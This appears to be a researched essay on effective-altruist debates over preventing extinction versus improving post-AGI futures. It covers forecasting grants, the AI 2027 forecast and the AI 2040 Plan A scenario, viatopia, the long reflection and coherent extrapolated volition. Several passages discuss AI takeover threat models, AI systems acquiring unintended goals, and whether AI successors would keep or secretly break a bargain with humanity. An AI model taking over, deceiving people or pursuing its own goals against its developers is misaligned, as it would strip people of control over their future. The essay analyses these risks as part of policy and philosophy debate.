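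Users voted by placing their avatars on a banner across the forum's front page, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They could attach a comment and change their position later. Any user could take part, so the voters were a self-selected group of that week's visitors. The forum's page for the event does not include the final distribution of votes, so the comments are the best remaining evidence of what people thought.

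Many voters were confused about extinction. MacAskill pointed out that *Homo sapiens* could die out without intelligent life dying out, for instance if AI systems took over and built a civilisation of their own. The debate statement counted only the end of all Earth-originating intelligence as extinction. Most work on AI safety tries to prevent a takeover after which the AI systems would still exist, so under this definition it counted as improving the future, not preventing extinction. A voter could think that stopping AI from killing everyone was the most important task in the world and still have to disagree with the statement. MacAskill expected few people who understood the wording to agree with it.

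The comments collected in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) support his point. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted against the statement because he thought the risk from AI deserved the most attention. Another user asked whether he had read the scale backwards. William Kiely thought the footnote completely changed the ordinary meaning of the statement, so he ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly. The same fear of AI could therefore lead people to vote at either end of the banner. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had raised the problem before voting opened. He guessed that an AI takeover would kill nearly all humans only about a third of the time, and he could not tell which side the other cases belonged on.

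On the second day, Tremlett considered fixing the question by counting an AI takeover as extinction only if the AI systems had no moral value of their own. Cotton-Barratt objected that voters would then have to agree about what is valuable before they could agree about what the question meant. He preferred to use MacAskill's list of four aims: having any future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. He would have set the first and last aims against the middle two, which would have put preventing AI takeover back with preventing extinction, where most people expected it to be.

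Others doubted that the division was very useful under any wording, because few projects fall on only one side. Peter Wildeford noted that policy work on global catastrophes usually deals with many threats at once, most of which would not kill everybody. Dan Keys, commenting on Tremlett's announcement, compared AI takeover to a serious car crash. A crash might kill you or leave you with a much worse life, and careful driving protects you from both. If preventing takeover is the best way to serve both aims, voters had to compare the value of a project with itself.

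This objection is strong against the debate as a whole but weaker against end-state work. Research on what a good society would be like after the transition does little to keep anyone alive, so it is one of the few activities that the question does separate from preventing extinction. But the debate statement grouped this research with nearly all of AI safety. A heavy vote for better futures could therefore have come entirely from people who wanted more research on controlling AI systems, or from people who doubted that survival would be good. One voter wrote that the far future looked bad on average, so reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm.

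Several of those who favoured preventing extinction gave tractability as their reason. Tremlett himself was unconvinced that anyone could improve the long-term future except by preventing extinction. He was also uneasy about trying, since visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad to him now.

Two voters disagreed about how much attention the subject gets. Derek Shiller thought that few people were working out how to reach a worthwhile future. Ollie Base replied that nearly every political movement is trying to steer humanity somewhere better, and that effective altruists were wrong to think of this as their own obscure interest. Shiller answered that those movements assume the world will keep working as it has for the past fifty years, while hardly anyone is planning for a time when AGI is commonplace. Forum counts measure roughly the right thing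 if Shiller is right, but on Base's view they leave out almost everyone who thinks about good futures.

### Signs of growing interest

The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* attracted a lot of interest. Its page lists 16 posts. A live symposium with MacAskill and other guests received 154 comments, and the general discussion received 175. Three of the posts were from one author's series on whether other civilisations would use the universe if ours did not, so interest was somewhat narrower than the number of posts suggests.

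The subject came up again on the EA Forum on 20 April 2026, when six posts by MacAskill from the *better futures* series, which Forethought had already published, appeared there with a thread for discussing them with his colleague Fin Moorhouse. Together the six posts take more than three hours to read. By that evening each had between 21 and 27 points, the forum's measure of approval, and most had no comments. The discussion thread had 40 points and seven comments. A single day is too short to judge how many readers were interested, so this is mainly evidence of interest among the forum's organisers.

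The forum's list of posts labeled "long reflection" is dated two months after the six posts but includes none of them, so someone who relied on that label would miss all six.

A training course is a stronger sign of attention, because it takes months of participants' time. AIS Collab (2026) announced a pilot of a nine-week, part-time Better Futures Fellowship, starting on 31 August, for people deciding whether to focus on such work. Participants spend five weeks discussing research by MacAskill and his colleagues and four on a project that must produce something public. However, the course's stated subject is improving the future if humanity survives, which is broader than end-state work, and the pilot will train only a small number of people.

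Workshops on society after AGI are harder to classify as forecasting or end-state work. In February 2025, the research group Convergence Analysis published a report on its Threshold 2030 conference, which was about modelling the economic futures that AI might bring. The EA Forum lists the report under AI forecasting, but modelling how an economy would work with very little human labour is at least preparation for end-state work.

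### Do posts on good futures fall when forecasting rises?

The posts' dates allow a rough version of the timing test for crowding out, which checks whether posts on good futures become scarcer as forecasting grows. The AI forecasting figures here are rounded.

| Year | AI forecasting | Flourishing futures | Long reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80 | 15 | 2 |
| 2023 | 80 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
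| 2025 | 125 | 1 (to April) | 3 |

Publications and forum debates don't show forecasting crowding out work on good end states. Posts on flourishing futures fell by nearly three quarters in 2023, while the number of forecasting posts was steady. In 2024, forecasting posts halved, but the number of posts on flourishing futures stayed the same. Forecasting posts tripled in 2025, the year *AI 2027* was published, and the number of posts on the long reflection barely changed.

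The test is weak, though, because the numbers are so small that one event can change them. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding contest with $100,000 in prizes, and at least two of that year's 15 posts were about it. People may also have stopped applying the labels while still writing about good futures. The same user last revised the descriptions of all three labels in July 2022. Posts also disappear from the lists. In late 2024 the EA Forum's *Flourishing futures* page included a post on the value of optimistic approaches to the long-term future, which is missing from the later copy.

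Three people wrote all seven posts on the long reflection from 2024 and 2025. Cotton-Barratt and Aldred wrote the four from 2024, and both also have posts on the list for AI forecasting. Jordan Arel wrote the three from 2025. In one post, Arel asked whether any funding was available for improving the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk. It got six points and one comment.

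Some authors have written about both subjects, which is necessary if forecasting is to take time away from work on good futures. Aldred's posts on timelines date from 2022 and 2023, before his reading list. He may have come to the long reflection late because he was busy with timelines, or what he learned about timelines may have led him to it, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

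## What has forecasting achieved, and does it take effort from planning?

Forecasters can publicly cite decisions they influenced, but none that they clearly improved. The people who argued about forecasting grants in 2026 offered very little evidence on whether forecasting takes effort away from planning. The most useful case on this question is the AI Futures Project, which spent more than half a year on a prediction and then about a year on a plan.

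### The 2026 dispute over grants

Abramovitch compares forecasting with cryptocurrency. He thinks enthusiasts for both started with a tool and looked for problems it might solve, when they should have started with a problem. If forecasts were as useful as funders hoped, he argues, most of the money would now go to teams of forecasters working on important questions, or to subsidies for markets on those questions. Instead it goes to platforms and software. He estimates that commercial prediction markets now handle roughly $500 billion in trades a year, but the information they give the public is the odds on basketball players and on the price of bitcoin five minutes from now.

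He accepts that a long shot can be worth funding, because one big success can make up for many failures. But he thinks such a funder has to stop when the successes don't come, and that forecasting has had enough money and time to produce them. He knows of no case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something effective altruists care about. He thinks people continue because moving a prediction market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world's understanding.

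Both Abramovitch and his main opponent, Rosenberg, declared an interest. Abramovitch earned a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket and still ranks eighth on Manifold two years after he stopped, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting useful. Rosenberg co-founded his institute with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research established modern judgmental forecasting. Abramovitch told him that people who work in forecasting should assume they overrate it. That is a good reason to give less weight to Rosenberg's judgement of private cases, but not to evidence that outsiders can check.

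Rosenberg's best public example of forecasting's influence is a call for proposals. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon get nearly full marks on most existing tests of AI ability. The tournament also showed that progress on those tests would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg heard that these findings helped persuade Coefficient Giving to ask for proposals for better tests, and the funder's public write-up cites the tournament. So a forecast did influence a decision, but Rosenberg doesn't document whether the new tests then improved anything.

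Most of his other examples are confidential, though funders have seen the details. He says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards to put in place as their models become more capable, and has advised senior US national security officials. The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and several newspapers publicly cite the institute's research, which shows that people pay attention to it.

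Influence can also be harmful. One commenter pointed out that superforecasters in the same tournament had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at only 1%, which the commenter called ludicrous. Companies that took advice from people with that view might have adopted worse policies. Rosenberg answered that his institute's work in this area had mostly covered biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agree. This answers the specific charge, though both groups could be wrong. He concedes that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated how fast AI improves on benchmarks, and that forecasting research has had far less impact than he once dreamed of.

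Rosenberg argues that even those errors are useful. Economists have a lot of influence over policy on AI and jobs, and many of them expect much smaller effects than the AI safety community does. If researchers record each group's predictions, governments will later know which group to trust. This is a reasonable argument for cheap, regular surveys of experts, but nobody can test it for several years, and Abramovitch complains that funders have already heard enough promises about the future.

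### Which kinds of forecasting?

Several participants thought the dispute lumped together activities that funders should judge separately. One was a superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has made forecasting grants. This commenter distinguished research on more accurate techniques, platforms that spread the habit of forecasting, efforts to build forecasting into influential institutions, and forecasts provided for anyone to use. The commenter thought improving accuracy was the least worthwhile, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%.

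The same commenter was more hopeful about institutions after investigating a grant to set up forecasting at a security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed for the investigation saw accurate forecasts as a by-product and cared more about having to write clear questions, discuss disagreements openly and break an argument into parts. If they are right, Abramovitch's search for a forecast that improved a decision would miss much of the benefit. But this benefit is very hard to demonstrate, so a sceptical funder has little reason to accept it without evidence.

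Eli Lifland, a co-author of both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, agreed that judgmental forecasting doesn't have a great record so far. He said he had moved to work like *AI 2027* because it involves deeper thinking and its main value lies in new frameworks rather than particular numbers. He expects judgmental forecasting to become more useful as AGI approaches, when there will be better trends to extrapolate and more questions that people can define precisely.

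Abramovitch replied that he mainly meant judgmental forecasting and prediction markets. He also dislikes *AI 2027*, but for a different reason. He thinks its predictions are so aggressive that AI safety advocates will look like the boy who cried wolf. He cited its predictions that most humans at the leading AI company would no longer be able to contribute usefully by June 2027, and that a robot economy would fill large parts of the ocean by early 2030. He offered to bet that the robot economy would cover less than 20% of the oceans at the end of 2032, and Lifland gave only about a one in three chance that it would cover more.

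Lifland's answer shows why different kinds of forecast need different tests. A tournament question about next year's benchmark scores can be settled within a year, so forecasters can be ranked on it. A timelines model may miss the date and still show which input matters most, as the AI Futures Project's model did when a single estimate from METR moved its forecast. A scenario combines hundreds of claims, some of which its authors think are more likely false than true. Scoring each claim would do little to help a reader judge whether the scenario as a whole was worth reading.

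The time that forecasting projects take varies just as much. The organiser of an annual survey, in which hundreds of people predict AI's progress over the coming year, spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that helpers had spent another 20 to 60. Even so, the organiser called the decision to run it borderline. *AI 2027* took a whole team months. If forecasting takes professionals away from planning, it probably does so mostly through big scenarios and models, because a survey takes only a week or two of work to run.

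### The 2022 argument about displacement

The worry that forecasting draws people away from solutions is older than this dispute. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, then a large donor to effective altruist projects, offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its estimates of three probabilities. The first two were the probabilities that AGI would arrive by 2043 and by 2100. The third was the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or lose most of humanity's potential.

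A critic on the EA Forum argued that the prize could make AI safety researchers less effective. Nobody knew which approach to the problem would work, so the field did best when people pursued whatever they judged most promising, and a large reward for one narrow kind of task would pull them away from that. The critic also thought that someone could in principle predict everything about AGI correctly and do nothing to make it safer, because forecasting and problem-solving took different ways of thinking. Forecasters get good results by comparing existing arguments, while the field needed people to produce new ideas, most of which would fail.

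The critic added that technical work helps forecasting more than forecasting helps technical work. A researcher who spends a year on a technical approach learns a lot about how hard the problem is, which improves her forecasts, but a year of forecasting teaches her much less about how to solve it.

One commenter replied that forecasting means improving your models of the world, and that probabilities help weed out bad models. They cited forecasts of nuclear risk from October 2022, which had affected some decisions. People also need some estimate of how serious AI risk is before they can conclude that working on it should come first. Another commenter thought the prize might be justified if it changed the funder's mind. If the winning entry had shown that catastrophe was very likely, the fund might have moved nearly all its money to AI.

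By the next day the critic thought the arguments less important, since the facts of a particular case would usually outweigh them. The remaining claim was that more forecasting is wasteful if someone's estimates already favour direct work and no likely finding would change that. This is hard to dispute, but how much it matters depends on the case. It is a strong objection to yet another estimate of when AGI will arrive if no reader would act differently because of it, but a very weak objection to a forecast that a government is waiting for.

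The prize never tested whether forecasting displaces other work, because FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the fund collapsed with it. In any case, the critic was worried about losing technical solutions to alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), not research on good end states.

The 2026 dispute adds little evidence. Abramovitch says forecasting has diverted money from other causes, but he names no project that lost out. Rosenberg says better forecasts help talent and money go where they are needed, but he doesn't say how many people moved or where they went. One reader observed that almost all of Rosenberg's defence concerned AI, so funders should compare his institute with other AI safety projects, and Rosenberg agreed. This suggests that forecasting competes for grants with other AI safety work, and the funding figures showed that end-state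 work is a tiny part of that field.

Better evidence on whether forecasting takes effort from planning may arrive soon. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. If he is right, many human forecasters will have time for other work, whatever funders decide, and researchers could observe what they choose to do.

### From AI 2027 to Plan A

AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, which announced *AI 2027* in April 2025, described forecasting as the group's "natural focus" but added that the group might also write about what should be done. The forecast already included some planning. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that after finishing one ending, they wrote another from roughly the same starting point because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Their announcement summed up the two endings as an AI takeover and a "utopia (sort of)".

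A year later, the AI Futures Project took a less favorable view of *AI 2027*'s hopeful ending. When introducing *AI 2040: Plan A*, it said the earlier scenario had predicted either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It presented the new scenario, published in July 2026, as what should happen instead. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* also wrote the plan. The fifth, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the text and gave the fullest summary of the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

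The plan begins with a 2029 deal between the United States and China, which do not trust each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gave four principles for the deal. Governments should buy time, make AI companies publish their research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the progress reversible. Reversibility means that if the deal fails, the two sides destroy the data centres built since it began, so nobody can restart the race with far more computing power than before.

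Both countries then raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Very large numbers of these AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives on a citizen's dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, adjusted for falling prices. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Humans go on making policy, and superintelligence follows.

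Alexander gave three reasons why the team doesn't recommend waiting much longer. Arms control treaties tend to break down. A country could secretly train a dangerous system on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never find, which the team calculates would take somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a small laboratory could eventually do what now takes a giant data centre. The recommended timetable therefore depends on forecasts.

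According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors also forecast a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be a 15% risk of total catastrophe. A Semafor reporter thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. The authors would presumably accept part of that, since they deliberately wrote the American government as unusually wise, though they tried to make every other country behave as it plausibly would.

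### How far the plan describes the end state

The plan covers the world after superintelligence in an epilogue and in a supplement on governing space, one of 17 on its website. Alexander said the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared Washington policymakers would find it weird to read about auctions for galaxies.

In the epilogue, delegates advised by superintelligent systems negotiate a treaty on space. Everybody receives a claim on the resources of space, which they may sell. The authors considered both a waiting period before sales and a staged distribution, with a tenth of the resources handed out at once, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Another proposal would give 10% to people who had behaved altruistically. Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, apply everywhere.

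These are rules for dividing resources and a minimum standard of treatment. People may build whatever societies they like within these limits, and the authors don't try to say which would be good. The epilogue is end-state work in this report's terms, but it is mostly about a fair procedure and some basic limits.

Readers first criticised the procedure. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post, argues that if people can trade their claims to space for property on Earth, whoever is rich when AGI arrives will end up owning most of space permanently. Someone with a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much usable energy as someone with one, and could use it for something like a thousand times as many years of life, not just for luxury. The post compares the scheme to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary citizens received shares in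 state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few people took control.

The same writer suggested banning the sale of these claims, as most countries ban the sale of organs, or leaving most of space unallocated so that later generations could compete for it. The writer also feared that people who expect AGI to freeze the distribution of wealth have a reason to take what they can now and to fight safety rules that might delay their gains. Still, the writer ranked the world of Plan A, including its epilogue, among the best 5% of outcomes to expect.

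Much of this depends on whether most people would sell their claims. Another reader doubted they would, because a claim on a ten-billionth of the reachable universe would be worth so much that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. If so, the claims would stay widely spread, but religious and political fanatics would keep theirs too, and could tell their AI systems to keep them and their descendants faithful to a creed for ever. A defender of the epilogue answered that "live and let live" has usually worked better than wars over whose religion is right, and that few dogmas would last a thousand years unchanged. But AI-enforced loyalty has no precedent, so the historical record offers limited reassurance about it.

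Another commenter asked why the delegates would settle the treaty before asking their AI advisers what an ideal civilisation would look like. The supplement already relies on superintelligence to work out what counts as torture, which depends on hard questions about the nature of bad experiences. A system able to answer those could probably answer other questions in moral philosophy too. One of the plan's authors largely agreed. He thought it would basically be right to hand such problems to AI systems, and said the team had written out a concrete answer because they wanted to offer more than a formula. He also accepted that AI systems might not be good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

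*On Owning Galaxies*, a post from January 2026, six months before the plan, raises a more basic doubt. It argues that people expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence only because they lack imagination. If so, rules about who may sell a galaxy would not matter. Anyone defending the plan would have to explain why far more powerful AI systems would respect the treaty, and in the plan their compliance depends entirely on alignment having been solved first.

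### Did forecasting lead to the plan or delay it?

The forecast *AI 2027* seems to have delayed the same group's plan, *AI 2040*, only slightly. The forecast took more than half a year, and work on the plan began within a few months after *AI 2027* came out. If the group had skipped the forecast, it might have published a plan in late 2025 or early 2026 instead of July 2026. The rush to finish the plan also delayed the group's August forecast.

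A plan written that early would have been different and probably worse. The team tests policies by "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy succeeds and seeing where the story breaks down. This is the method of *AI 2027*, except that it starts with a recommendation. The plan also depends on particular estimates. In *Plan A*, a list of suggested research published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) gave the team's best guess that cutting computing power for AI research tenfold would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower. His 80% range was 3.5 to 8 times. Without an estimate like this, nobody can say how much time a limit on chips would gain.

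*AI 2027* also gave the plan an audience. Millions of people had read the forecast, including Vice President JD Vance. In the EA Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, one user could not see who the new scenario was for, since politicians have never heard of many of its ideas. Another guessed that politicians' staff would read it, and doubted that Senator Bernie Sanders would have interviewed Kokotajlo without *AI 2027*.

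The case that forecasting leads to work on end states is weaker. The team reached that subject last and put it where the fewest people would see it. Larsen wrote that they were especially uncertain about the part of the scenario covering the structure of government and society after very advanced AI, which was further outside their expertise, and he invited others to take it up. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the team had aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped others would turn it into a more inspiring plan. Lack of expertise and fear of seeming strange appear to have limited the group's end-state work more than the time it spent forecasting.

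One small group can't represent the whole field, and this one was unusual from the start because it had said it might make recommendations. Most forecasting organisations have never published anything like *AI 2040*. Larsen wants other people to write many more scenarios, both predictions and recommendations. If forecasters elsewhere respond, that would be better evidence that forecasting leads to planning, because this team had planning in mind all along.

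The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, part of its Existential Hope programme, instead began with two hopeful futures, one built on controllable AI tools and the other on decentralised technology, and then attached forecasting questions to them. This lets forecasters help end-state work directly, since the writers would learn from low odds on an early step that a future they find attractive is becoming less likely. But forecasting helps only with the steps. Forecasters can estimate whether AI systems will still be controllable tools in ten years, but their estimates can't show whether a world built on such tools would be better than a decentralised one.

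## What would it mean to specify a good end state?

Anyone comparing two possible worlds needs some account of what makes a world good. Such an account can be as brief as a list of disasters to avoid or as detailed as a novel about a whole society.

### From a list of disasters to a full description

The simplest way to specify a good end state is to list outcomes to avoid. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey on the EA Forum, mentions mass suffering, extinction and permanent disempowerment, which nearly all value systems count as bad. People agree on such a list easily because it leaves so much unspecified. A world could avoid all three disasters and still be unjust, or far worse than it had to be.

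One way to describe a good future is to list the benefits it should contain. In *Positive visions for AI* (2024), Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder hoped that AI would take over paperwork and housework, tutor people individually, help countries settle disputes without fighting, and speed up cures for diseases. Hardly anyone would object to these benefits, but a competent dictator could deliver most of them, so the list doesn't settle who should hold power.

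Another approach is to describe a good intermediate condition, such as MacAskill's viatopia, and leave the end state open. One could also specify only a procedure for choosing the end state. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what people would want if they were better informed.

Finally, a writer can describe the society itself. According to the survey, people most often cite Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live long, comfortable lives alongside far more intelligent machines that run most things. The survey also summarises a proposal called stratified utopia, which divides the universe into shells around the Earth. The inner shells preserve recognisably human life for people who care about family, parties and sacred places. The outer shells serve people who want as much as possible of something, such as happiness,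 and don't mind where it is. Because the two groups want different resources, each could get about 99% of what it wants.

These approaches don't fall into a strict order. For example, a constitution for choosing the future could set every voting rule without specifying what people should vote for.

### Viatopia

MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life, but knows that a good education will keep her options open. In viatopia, a society that doesn't yet know what future it wants would likewise have its options open.

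In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls to work out what it might contain. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, including health, freedom of thought and wealth. A composer and a missionary have very different aims, but illness would get in the way of both. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

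A society heading somewhere terrible would also find most of these useful, so they can't be enough by themselves. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society steer well:

- A wide variety of futures remain possible.
- People are able to reflect on their values and want to do so.
- Better arguments tend to win in public debate over time.
- Decision-making helps people achieve what they value as fully as possible.
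- The whole arrangement is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

He calls the list provisional. It is also less neutral than the list of primary goods. Almost everyone wants to be healthy, but a religious community that believes it already has the truth may not want institutions that encourage its members to question its teachings.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older ways of thinking about progress. Utopians work out the ideal society and aim for it. He thinks they have a bad record, because thinkers from Plato onwards have confidently described perfect societies that now look dystopian. The philosopher Karl Popper instead recommended "piecemeal engineering", or solving the most urgent problems one at a time with no grand plan. The futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar outlook protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot to like in this but doubts that it would work during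 the transition, when many huge problems will arrive together and people will have to decide which come first. His example is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom and security.

Viatopia, as MacAskill has described it so far, doesn't answer that question either. His list includes abundance, which is a reason to speed up, and a very low risk of catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. To choose between them, a government would need to know how much of one to give up for the other. It could at least see from the list what it is trading, which a piecemeal reformer might not notice until later.

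He has since suggested a more practical use for such a broad description. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI systems may acquire goals during training even if their developers do not intend it, because they learn from text written by people who had goals. Developers might therefore do better to give them a goal that few people would dispute, such as a world in which power is widely distributed, AI systems are not in charge and people can reflect. He would not want AI systems to promote a particular moral theory. He also takes seriously the opposite view, that an AI with no vision of the good is safest because it has no reason to seek power, and he thinks only experiments can settle the question.

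### The long reflection as one version of viatopia

Years earlier, MacAskill had described one possible viatopia, which he called the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero. Then perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and in the meantime nobody would settle the stars or commit civilisation to a single plan. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects his early statements of the idea.

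Proposed lengths vary widely. The EA Forum's page on the subject quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote of centuries or more, and MacAskill, who suggested a million years in another 2018 interview. These periods are short compared with the possible future. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001% of it, which is like spending about seven hours of an eighty-year life choosing a career.

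MacAskill imagined AI systems helping with the reflection by producing arguments in moral philosophy, and perhaps new moral experiences, while humans judged what is right, at least at first. People might then hand over more of the judging very gradually. He thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, because that would close off other options.

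Much of the appeal is political, because groups that disagree about the best future could all support a period of reflection, since each can hope the others will change their minds. If they never agree, they could compromise, with some of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing and the rest pursuing pure bliss. MacAskill also considered giving each person an equal share of the universe and letting people trade, much as the epilogue of *AI 2040* later proposed. He thought this would turn out fairly well, but worried that if ethics has a correct answer, many of the owners would miss it.

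Viatopia is a looser idea than the long reflection, which requires near-perfect security and a very long delay before humanity expands into space. A society could count as a viatopia without either, for example by settling other planets under rules that later generations could change.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a procedure that might take much less time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a powerful AI to predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agree.

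Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would honor his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Moral growth can change a volition too. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that he is protecting other people. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred, his extrapolated volition does not include the murder.

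Yudkowsky names three things that make an AI's prediction of a person's wishes less reliable. Spread is how uncertain the AI is about what the person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with a man who would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is today.

The AI next looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes with no strong opposition. The strength of a preference matters as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky writes that if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill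 everyone's life with cheesecake but a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecake we have. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop, visibly and safely, rather than guess.

By the time Yudkowsky published the essay, he had changed his mind about part of it. He now thought of coherent extrapolated volition as a starting procedure, used only to find out what humanity wanted next, which might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. He might have to drop his rules about how much agreement the AI needs, because a permanent requirement to compromise could stop humanity from ever adopting better rules.

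He preferred a procedure to a list of moral principles because the programmers could be wrong. He suspected that some practice everyone now accepts, perhaps sending children to school or keeping chimpanzees in cages, will horrify later generations as slavery horrifies us. A fixed list would preserve such a mistake, but an AI that predicted our future regret could act on it now.

The long reflection has the same purpose, but living people do the thinking and can see for themselves whether an argument persuades them, whereas under coherent extrapolated volition they have to trust a prediction. Yudkowsky also admits that the programmers of coherent extrapolated volition still decide where the procedure starts. For instance, they would have to decide whether to extrapolate the wishes of animals and digital minds as well as those of living humans.

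### Five groups of visions

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts the proposals into five overlapping groups and treats them as ingredients that people can combine. It draws almost entirely on AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy, and it leaves out visions in which AI replaces humanity.

**Abundance that rewards cooperation.** If AI makes everyone enormously rich, fighting over a larger share becomes a bad bet. AI agents could also make it easier to find, negotiate and enforce agreements. The first effect depends on people caring less about each extra dollar as they get richer. Suppose a ruler can fight for a chance to double her wealth, but will fall to bare subsistence if she loses. If every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to her satisfaction, she needs at least a 77% chance of winning to justify fighting when she starts with ten times subsistence,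 and 91% when she starts with a thousand times. If every extra dollar matters to her as much as the last, the threshold stays close to 50% however rich she is. Competition for status is even harder to reduce this way, since one person's gain is always another's loss. The argument's main gap is that it doesn't cover the period before abundance arrives, when rivals may scramble for position.

Under **liberal pluralism**, communities live by their own values, and nobody may impose a utopia on anyone else. The main protection is the right to leave, which assumes that leaving remains a real option even when some people or AI systems are vastly more powerful than others. The biggest worry in the survey is enforcement, because some authority has to be strong enough to make every community let its members go, and nobody can have the right to leave that authority.

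**Waypoint futures** include viatopia and the long reflection. Both depend on the assumption that learning more before committing is worth the delay. The main gap is that making the world safe enough for reflection may require irreversible decisions about global government or space, which are among the decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. Another question raised in the survey is who would decide that the reflection was finished.

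In a **bargain with AI successors**, humanity accepts a limited part of the universe, and AI systems that could take everything leave that part alone. This works only if humans have some leverage or the AI systems have their own reasons to keep the deal, such as wanting to look trustworthy to other powerful beings. People would also need to know whether an AI meant to keep its promise. If they understood its thinking well enough to tell, they could probably have built an aligned AI and would not need a bargain.

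**Preference extrapolation** specifies a good end state by working out what people would want. Coherent extrapolated volition is the centralised version. In the decentralised version, each person has an AI that extrapolates her wishes and bargains with other people's AIs. Both versions assume that an AI can work out what people would want without distorting it, and nobody knows how to check that it has. The decentralised version has a further problem. If everybody makes the same mistake, all ten billion personal AIs may start from it, and bargaining won't expose it.

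According to the survey, people's preferences among these groups depend heavily on which threats from AI worry them most, whether they think attack will be easier than defence, and whether they believe there are moral truths that a clever enough reasoner could discover. For example, someone who mainly fears that terrorists will misuse AI will accept more concentrated power than someone who mainly fears dictatorship. Forecasters can help with the first two beliefs. Some apparent disagreements about the ideal society may therefore be disagreements about facts, which better forecasts could narrow.

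### Destinations, generators and the missing transition

The survey distinguishes visions that specify a destination from those that specify a generator, meaning a set of conditions or a process that should produce good outcomes. A bargain with AI successors is a destination because it fixes who gets what. Viatopia is a generator, as is liberal pluralism, which only sets the terms on which communities develop.

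The difference matters most for lock-in, because supporters of a destination will close off other options to secure it, while supporters of a generator regard closing off options as failure. Supporters of a generator can also count a world as a success even if it looks nothing like what they imagined.

But a generator may need some lock-in. The right to leave protects nobody if people can abolish it, and a rule against permanent rules would itself have to be permanent. The survey suggests treating such rules like constitutions, which are hard to change but not impossible. This helps, though a rule that is hard enough to change is locked in in practice. A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed aiming for viatopia "all the way down", so that society would never settle on a final answer. That would make an intermediate stage the end state, and society would give up whatever it could have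 gained by committing to something.

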